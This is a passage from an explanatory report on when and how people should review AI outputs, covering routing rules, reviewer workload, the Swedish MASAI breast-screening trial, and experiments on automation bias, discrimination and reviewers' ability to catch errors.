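Establishing that a group of outputs is safe to release requires checking many cases. By Lonkar's formula, the company would have to check 179 invoices without finding an error to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1.7%, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. The formula assumes independent cases, so 179 invoices from one supplier with one layout would provide much weaker evidence.

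The classic way to use a confidence score is the reject option, or C. K. Chow's rule. The system declines to decide when its confidence falls below a threshold. If a review costs €5, an error costs €500 and the reviewer is always right, the system would send a person every invoice it was less than 99% sure of.

Chow's rule uses only the system's confidence, while "learning to defer" also takes into account how accurate the reviewer is. Developers use past cases and experts' decisions about them to train a model to send each new case to either the system or the reviewer, whichever is more likely to be right. For example, the invoice tool might be 80% sure of both a smudged total and an unusual tax code. If reviewers read smudged totals correctly 95% of the time but get unusual tax codes right only 60% of the time, Chow's rule would send both to a person, while learning to defer would send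 only the total. The method needs many cases with known answers, and its estimates go out of date when the reviewers change.

Even without such a model, an organisation can apply the same test to a group of cases. Sending them to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the system on those cases. In the river study, Yu and colleagues calculated that the reviewer had to be correct about 93% of the time.

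More elaborate methods do not reliably beat a simple confidence rule such as Chow's. On the river data, Chow's rule had a loss of 0.416 per day, where each review counts as 1. A model that estimated the risk of error from six groups of signals had a loss of 0.567, although it ranked errors slightly better. Across 12 predictors, this model beat Chow's rule on six. Two forms of learning to defer had losses of 1.048 and 1.310, more than having a perfect reviewer check every day. Yu and colleagues built both around a fixed predictor and trained them on simulated expert decisions, so this was a limited test of learning to defer.

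How well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones can matter more than small differences in accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 cases in which the agent had to answer an audit question from a patient's records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At 2,000 cases a day, that is a difference of 192 reviews a day. *The Checking Problem* advises buyers to ask vendors whether a tool signals when it is likely to be wrong and whether its citations are traceable, instead of asking how accurate it is.

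### When a confidence score cannot decide

A score tested on one kind of case may be worthless on another. Yu and colleagues warn that their risk model can underestimate the risk of error for an unfamiliar river. They therefore measured how far each case was from the training data, and treated distant cases as having at least a 50% chance of error. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, this safeguard flagged every case, so the system sent everything to a person. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and unlimited in number. The safeguard also can't detect a change that leaves the inputs looking normal. If a government changes the rules for housing support, for example, the claimants look the same as before but the old answers are wrong.

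Text from language models often comes with no usable score. A language model assigns probabilities to words, but a probable sentence can be false. The model can state its confidence if asked, but that number is useful only if someone has tested it on similar work. Lonkar recommends recording a missing score as missing instead of filling in a value, and deciding in advance how to treat such cases. For pilot projects, *The Checking Problem* suggests running the same input three times and checking that the cited passages exist. An organisation could also use these tests to choose which outputs a person reviews, although three matching answers may all contain the same mistake.

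When a loss would be very large or irreversible, the formula allows a company to skip review only if the error rate is lower than anyone can establish. Suppose an agent can make an irreversible payment of €5 million. With the same reviewer and review cost as before, the company should release the payment unreviewed only if the chance of error is below about 1 in 600,000. To show that the error rate is this low, it would have to check about 1.8 million payments without finding a mistake. Requiring approval for every such payment is simpler, although frequent approval requests create problems of their own. Some decisions legally require a person, and Darapaneni and colleagues treat these as fixed constraints that apply whatever the cost.

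The formula also doesn't work for value judgements, because p has no clear meaning when there is no agreed correct answer. If software is 95% confident that a dying parent is not "good cause" for a late benefits claim, that may only mean that caseworkers usually refused such claims in the past.

Finally, a case should go to a person when other evidence contradicts the output, however high the score. In Lonkar's example, a bank statement shows a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees as a negative amount. The software reads every digit correctly but drops the minus sign. A separate check finds that the running balance no longer adds up, so the system sends the record to a reviewer and blocks it from the accounts until someone resolves the conflict.

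Human review can catch errors that an AI system misses, but a second AI model may miss them too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) explains why, using the example of AI systems that write software and check it for flaws. If one model makes a certain mistake in 10% of cases and an independent checker misses 10% of those mistakes, the mistake gets through in 1% of cases. If the checker learned from similar data and misses half of the first model's mistakes, that rises to 5%. Agreement between two closely related models is therefore weak grounds for skipping human review. An organisation can test for shared weaknesses by comparing how often the checker misses the first model's errors with how often it misses errors from other sources.

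Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse the action, how quickly someone has to act, whether the result can be reliably verified, and whether an attacker might be trying to manipulate the system. These criteria can also justify leaving people out. In a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which prohibited human help, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. Software patches suit automation better than benefit decisions do because developers can test patches.

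### Four routing rules

Most arrangements use one of four rules or a mixture of them.

| Rule | Where it works best | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | Outputs are few and each one matters | Volume grows until reviewers approve outputs without examining them |
| Review outputs with low confidence | The score is calibrated and cases are familiar | Confident errors reach nobody |
| Review outputs with serious consequences | Staff can identify the serious cases in advance | Small errors accumulate, and serious cases that look minor get through |
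| Review a random sample | The organisation wants to measure the error rate | Most individual errors get through, including 95% of them with a 5% sample |

Reviewing a random sample does little to protect people whose cases aren't in it, but it reveals errors that the other rules miss. If a company reviews only low-confidence invoices, it never learns how often the high-confidence ones are wrong, and its records may look excellent while the tool gets worse.

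Reviewing only the cases that AI flags can miss errors elsewhere. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a simulation of SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food, to compare this approach with one that also uses ordinary review to find errors among the other cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was capable of detecting, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target with the AI-only approach and 25 with the combined one. Flagging more of the detectable errors would not close the whole gap, because the AI cannot detect some types of error. The numbers depend on assumptions about detection and correction, but the reason for the gap should apply to any system in which AI chooses the cases for review.

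The rules work best together. An organisation can first send a person every case where the law requires human review, the outcome is irreversible or the evidence conflicts, whatever the score. It can then apply the cost threshold to the other cases and send a random sample of those still unselected for review.

### How much review an organisation can afford

A rule may still select more cases than the staff can handle. If a system produces 2,000 outputs a day and a proper review takes three minutes, reviewing everything would take 100 hours a day. At seven hours of checking per person, that requires about 14 full-time reviewers, before allowing for holidays, illness or breaks.

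A combined rule needs far fewer reviews. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 outputs must go to a person, another 300 exceed the cost threshold, and the office samples 5% of the remaining 1,640. That makes 442 reviews, or about 22 hours of work, which three or four people could do.

If an office has its five reviewers check all 2,000 outputs, each output gets about one minute. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence that when promoted patent examiners had fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The office would do better to give 700 outputs the full three minutes and acknowledge that nobody has reviewed the rest.

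Yu and colleagues show that an office in this position should choose the outputs where review prevents the most loss on average, which are not always those most likely to be wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, reviewing an output with a 10% chance of a €50 error prevents an average loss of €3. Reviewing one with a 3% chance of a €5,000 error prevents €90. If the office reviews outputs in order of expected savings, each further review saves less.

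Scarce reviewer time also raises the threshold. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the cost of delaying other tasks in the cost of a review. If each €5 review also causes €10 of delay elsewhere, the invoice company's threshold rises from 1.7% to 5%. But a higher threshold lets more errors through, so an organisation that keeps raising it should ask whether it needs more reviewers or fewer outputs.

Naito argues that hiring more reviewers can't prevent overload for long where anyone can submit material and AI makes submitting it easy. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing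 the growth achieves more, since halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Some institutions have begun to limit submissions. According to Naito, the preprint server arXiv restricted each submitter to two papers a month in 2026.

Naito proposes to put a price on review effort and cap the amount that an institution accepts. The price would depend on features that a computer can count, such as a patent application's pages, claims and references, so nobody would have to judge a submission's content before deciding whether to admit it. Submissions above the cap could still get in by another route, for example after a waiting period tied to the submitter's identity. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed growth rates, the proposal delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most runs, this advantage disappears if the effect on workload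 fades within about six years.

The proposal suits patent offices and journals better than services that people urgently need. If a welfare office capped housing claims, it would have less work, but some people would be left without money. Naito recognises that the proposal can weaken due process and delay access. He excludes settings such as a hospital where a fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its own caseload. An organisation that generates the outputs itself can more easily reduce the workload by generating fewer. For example, the Australian government could have issued Robodebt notices only as fast as its staff could check them.

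### A routing rule in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that routing can save work without lowering quality comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that needed only one radiologist.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading without AI. The AI system, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe the rule:

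- **Scores 1 to 9:** one radiologist read the scan.
- **Score 10:** two radiologists read it.
- **The highest 1% of scores:** two radiologists read the scan, with instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
- **No score:** the scan received standard double reading.

Radiologists could see the risk score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the scan without the marks before turning them on. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists, and a radiologist always made the final decision.

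*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rule cut the number of readings by 44.2%, with 61,248 in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group. Only 7.2% of scans in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists still found more cancers with AI (338 compared with 262), and false alarms were almost equal (772 and 765).

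More detections do not by themselves prove that screening improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which indicate what the readers missed. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

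| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The result still met the standard the investigators had set beforehand, which was to rule out an increase of 20% or more. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

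An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women shows why the routing worked. Lång and colleagues report where radiologists found the 244 cancers in the AI group:

| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 scans an hour, the rate that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading for each cancer they found among scores 1 to 7. At score 10 they spent about half an hour per cancer, even with two people reading every scan. A second reader for all the low scores would have added a lot of work for very few cancers. The trial counted readings, not time, so the hours saved could be more or less than 44%.

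In the full trial, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the software placed in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling the whole group would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 they made.

MASAI tested the routing together with the marks and visible scores, so it can't show how much of the extra detection came from each. It also doesn't show that low-risk scans can go unread, since a radiologist read every one. Without that reading, screening would have missed the six cancers found among scans scored 1 to 7. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. A programme with less experienced readers might get worse results from single reading.

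Other programmes have had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's national programme reduced reading by 33.5% with AI while detecting more cancers. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and recalls stayed about the same. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that used AI to add human review. Two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan above a set AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither had selected it. This can catch cancers that both radiologists miss, but it doesn't reduce their initial reading.

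Other sectors can copy MASAI's method more easily than its numbers. Its investigators could set a threshold, keep a control group and later use medical records and a cancer registry to find what the readers had missed. A bank can learn which of its approved borrowers fail to repay, but not whether those it refused would have repaid. A welfare office may never hear again from a claimant it wrongly turned away. Before either reduces review of its "low-risk" decisions, it needs another way to find mistakes, such as having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again from the beginning without seeing the AI's answer.

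## Whether the reviewer can catch the errors

Human review prevents an error only if the reviewer recognises that the output is wrong and corrects it. The EDPS warns that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrong or harmful results. How much a reviewer helps depends on the person, the working conditions and the accuracy of the AI, since a reviewer who improves a mediocre system can make an excellent one worse.

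### Four conditions for effective review

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They name four conditions a person must meet to do this: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that staff can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. A person lacks causal power if the stop button is broken or if the organisation ignores their corrections by default. Ofqual's advisory group lacked it because the group could not change how the grading algorithm was applied.

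Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would do. The knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. In the invented benefits office, a caseworker who sees only "ineligible: income", without the calculation behind it, doesn't meet this condition.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion or the job itself can take it away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Telling that person to concentrate would not help much, because the design of the job causes the problem.

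Someone can meet all these conditions and still not want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could override its high rankings of applicants of colour. Someone may also lack the right intentions for a more ordinary reason, such as conflicting duties. A human resources (HR) manager may have to pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. These duties conflict if correcting the ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

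According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Someone who is blamed without having met all three conditions was not responsible, and this helps identify the "moral crumple zone" described earlier. Several people can meet the conditions and share the responsibility.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and one measure can strengthen some conditions while weakening others. Reviewers who must justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report only when they override an output, and expect to have trouble explaining why, they may accept one they believe is wrong.

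Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each condition is enough. An organisation can use their list to work out why its review is failing, but it has to measure what reviewers do to find out whether the review is failing.

### Telling wrong outputs from right ones

Reviewers who correct 80% of a system's errors may be better at detecting errors than reviewers who correct 50%, or they may just be quicker to override the system. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates the two possibilities with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error in the AI's output. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, how well a person can detect errors, from response bias, how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. "Detection ability" is a clearer name for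 sensitivity, which has a different meaning for medical tests.

The catch rate (s) and the false override rate (f) together show both. In the standard form of the theory, detection ability is

d′ = z(s) − z(f)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs has a d′ of about 1.65. So does a reviewer who catches 80% of errors but wrongly changes 21% of correct outputs, and one who catches 20% and wrongly changes 0.6%. All three are about equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. They differ in how much suspicion they need before they act.

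A manager who tells staff to be more sceptical of the software may change only their response bias, which is how readily they judge an output to be wrong. In that case, they will catch more errors but also spoil more outputs that were correct. Reviewers get better at telling errors from correct outputs when they have, for example, the source documents, more time or better knowledge of the subject.

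Unfair outputs are harder to count than inaccurate ones, because someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring tool invites 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants to interview. If fairness means inviting men and women at the same rate, the tool is making errors. But if it means treating equally qualified people alike, these figures alone don't show whether the tool is making errors. Reviewers with different standards will disagree about which outputs are wrong, so the organisation has to choose a standard before anyone can calculate a catch rate.

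### When review lowers accuracy

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of cases. Without review, the share of correct results is 1 − e. Review adds the errors that the reviewer corrects, s × e, and takes away the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, f × (1 − e). It therefore improves accuracy only if

s × e > f × (1 − e)

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs.

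| | AI 90% accurate | AI 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 980 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 50 of 100 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct outputs the reviewer spoils | 45 of 900 | 49 of 980 |
| Right after review | 905 | 941 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the better system has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to change wrongly. At 98% accuracy, 49 of the 59 overrides are mistakes. This is the prevalence problem again, with the reviewer's overrides in place of the tool's flags. This reviewer raises accuracy only when the AI is less than about 91% accurate. Even someone who caught every error of the 98% system would lower its accuracy by wrongly changing more than about 2% of its correct outputs.

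How readily a reviewer should override a system's output also depends on the system. The next table shows how many of 1,000 cases are right after each of the three equally able reviewers has reviewed them.

| Reviewer | AI 60% accurate | AI 90% accurate | AI 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom overrides (s = 20%, f = 0.6%) | 676 | 915 | 978 |
| Sometimes overrides (s = 50%, f = 5%) | 770 | 905 | 941 |
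| Often overrides (s = 80%, f = 21%) | 794 | 791 | 790 |

Of the reviewers, the one who often overrides does best with the poor system and worst with the other two. With the 98% system, even the reviewer most reluctant to override makes the results slightly worse. Reviewers therefore can't know how sceptical to be unless they know how accurate the system is.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how often a doctor who diagnoses 80% of patients correctly could tell whether an AI that diagnoses 90% correctly is right or wrong. If the diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree on 26% of patients. The AI will be correct for 18% of all patients in these disagreements, and the doctor for 8%. A doctor who always trusts their own judgment will lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to recognise the disagreements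 in which the AI is wrong, and general competence does not ensure that.

Review can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy, if the errors it prevents are much worse than the ones it adds. In the 98% example, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and creates 49. If the 10 are missed cancers and the 49 are unnecessary follow-up tests, review is worthwhile when missing a cancer does more than about five times as much harm as an unnecessary test. The benefits office has to make the same comparison between a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment.

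Sending only selected cases to the reviewer also helps, because e is then the error rate among those cases. If a confidence score is used to select 100 of the 1,000 cases, and they contain 12 of the 20 errors, the same reviewer corrects six and spoils about four correct cases. The number of correct cases then rises from 980 to 982 instead of falling to 941. The gain would be smaller if the cases that are hard for the AI were also hard for the person, which is likely in many kinds of work.

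The formula treats s and f as fixed, but they can change with the system's record. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, they can slip into what psychologists call learned carelessness. So when a system improves, it makes fewer errors, but reviewers may also catch a smaller share of them. As reviewers learn to trust the system, they may also spoil fewer correct outputs. An organisation therefore can't assume that the rates it measured with last year's version still hold.

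### What 106 experiments found

The largest body of evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They searched 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74 that reported how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. Participants ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

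To combine results from such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| People with AI compared with | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
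| The same, where people did better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI did better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The benefit to people may be somewhat overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published. They found no such signs of bias in the comparison with the better of the two.

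The relevant comparison depends on the available alternatives. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding things that oversight can achieve: a person takes over when the system fails, a person detects its errors, or the two together do better than either alone. If the law or professional ethics rules out leaving a decision to software, it is reasonable for a hospital to ask only whether its doctors do better with the tool than without it. But an organisation that adds a reviewer to guard against the AI's errors is claiming that the results are better with the reviewer than with the AI alone, and on average these experiments do not support that claim.

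People and AI together did outperform either alone where people were better than the AI to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate each time. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to leave the task to the AI. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To reach 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

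The kind of task also made a difference. Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but did better when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). Only 34 of the effects concerned creative tasks and the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Review is usually closer to choosing, because the reviewer accepts or rejects an output, though a doctor who rewrites a drafted letter is doing something closer to creating.

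Three experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to the AI beforehand. The average gain was 0.22, but with only four measured effects, the true result could easily be a loss. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, although both are common remedies.

Results varied greatly between experiments, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only part of the variation, so the average can't predict how well review will work in a particular office. The experiments also predate most research on current language models. Newer systems are more accurate on many tasks, so more work now falls into the category where the AI does better alone and human review reduced performance the most.

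People and AI can also be combined without one reviewing the other. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. Pooling needs several independent opinions on each case, so it takes more work than a single check. It also works only if people form their diagnoses separately, whereas a reviewer normally sees the AI's answer.

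### How wrong suggestions affect experts

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in May 2023, describes an experiment that isolates what happens when an expert sees a wrong output, which averages over many tasks don't show. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

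| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy on the last 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The third column is the catch rate. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%, so by this calculation only the very experienced group did better than the supposed AI, by about one point.

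The experiment is strong evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead specialists, but the size of the effect is less certain. The columns cover different images, some of which may have been harder, and the gap between them doesn't show how the same radiologists would have graded those images unaided. A grade can also be one step off without changing the patient's care. And a system that is wrong in 30% of cases is far worse than one that a screening programme would knowingly use.

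*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers assessed 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI and once without. They were looking for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 both times.

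In both studies, experienced readers were misled less by wrong suggestions. In the aneurysm study they were not misled at all, but each group had so few readers that this could be chance. A hospital can't rely on seniority alone, especially if it gives routine checking to its most junior staff.

### When the recommendations discriminate

Under EU law, human oversight is meant to protect people's rights as well as the accuracy of decisions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a summer 2023 experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

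The applicants were real people from an earlier stage of the study, in which 528 members of the public added up numbers against the clock and played a game where they received a loan and decided how much to repay. Gaudeul and colleagues used the results to train AI models that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" model used characteristics including gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each professional then chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants, with the generic AI (477 people), the fair AI (474) or no AI (460). Those with the generic AI were told that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

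The warning did not make the professionals more careful. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the one for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination.

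This happened although the professionals followed the AI only loosely. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. People can ignore much of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias. A high rate of overrides does not show that reviewers are removing discrimination, because they may be overriding the wrong recommendations.

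The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Applicants' gender and nationality still affected the reviewers' judgment after being removed from the software, because reviewers could still see them on the screen.

As for the four conditions, the professionals had the power to choose either applicant, and the screen showed how gender and nationality had affected each grade. Their intentions are more doubtful. The experiment paid them for how well their chosen applicants performed, not for being fair. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their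 decisions had been right.

Real recruiters also answer to an employer who wants good performance, so the incentive is realistic. The applicants were less realistic, because each was only six characteristics in a table and recruiters couldn't talk to them to learn something the AI did not know. The study shows that a general warning and the power to override are not enough to prevent discrimination. It doesn't test what would happen if an employer set a standard of fairness and rewarded staff for meeting it.

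### When a good system starts to fail

In the studies so far, the AI's error rate stayed much the same. An organisation may also expect a reviewer to notice when a reliable system breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in an experiment, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026).

The 48 participants, whom the study calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors in specialist training and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but had edited the recommendations so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last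 ten. In the last ten cases, the sound and its visual display also came from different recordings, to give participants another sign that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half had to listen and commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise it. Psychologists call this second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case for themselves. The first answers also showed how well these participants did without help.

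Accuracy after seeing the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone, so they must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct recommendations. In the other blocks they did better than the AI, so they caught some of its errors, but they did worse than participants had before seeing its advice. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and AI together should beat the AI alone, or at least do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed to meet the first standard in the first block and the second standard in the later blocks.

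Cognitive forcing, in which participants answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, did not help overall. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who answered first were correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who did not. These figures are also the share of AI errors that participants caught, and guessing would have given 50%. The cognitive forcing group's initial answers had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so some participants gave a correct answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one.

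Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported a decline when asked directly whether it had changed. Their trust in the AI fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. In the cognitive forcing group, participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

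A rough calculation suggests why the decline was hard to see. A doctor who is right about 80% of heart sounds, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, will disagree with a 90% accurate system about 26% of the time. If the system's accuracy falls to 60%, they will disagree about 44% of the time. In ten cases, disagreements would rise from about three to four. The doctor doesn't know which answer was right in each disagreement, and nobody tells them afterwards. Someone responsible for systemic oversight, who can compare hundreds of recommendations with confirmed diagnoses, could see the decline clearly.

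The task was harder than clinical practice in some ways and easier in others. Participants had only a recording and a few facts about each patient, while a doctor at the bedside could examine the patient and order other tests. Many were beginners, although neither experience nor self-rated skill changed the result. But they also worked in quiet surroundings, could replay each sound as often as they liked and were not responsible for a ward full of patients. The last block combined two faults, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the mismatched display. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the fall.

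### From the laboratory to daily work

Laboratory studies may underestimate reviewers in some respects. Experiments have to use cases with known answers, and most give people only information that the AI also has. Reviewers in those experiments can't find out facts that the system lacked, which may be their greatest advantage. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to exclude tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, so their average doesn't cover work that needs both.

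In another respect, the experiments probably overestimate reviewers, because experimenters include many errors to get enough data in an hour. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases in the mammography experiment and in half of all cases in the heart-sound experiment. A reviewer at work may see hundreds of correct outputs in a row, under time pressure, before meeting a wrong one. A short experiment also can't reproduce the carelessness that develops over months of using a system that is nearly always right.

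Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews more encouraging results from trials in real clinics, where doctors with AI did better than doctors without it. One is the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier. In another trial, with 685 patients, software marked possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. These trials show that AI can help doctors find more disease, but they don't compare doctors using AI with AI working alone, so they can't show how many of the AI's errors the doctors caught.

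Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as weaker because it comes from single studies or from designs with important limitations. He includes in this group the mammography experiment and a trial in which wrong AI advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. That is a fair judgment about how large the harm is in practice. But weak evidence of harm does not show that review works, and an organisation that introduces a reviewer as a safeguard needs evidence that it does.

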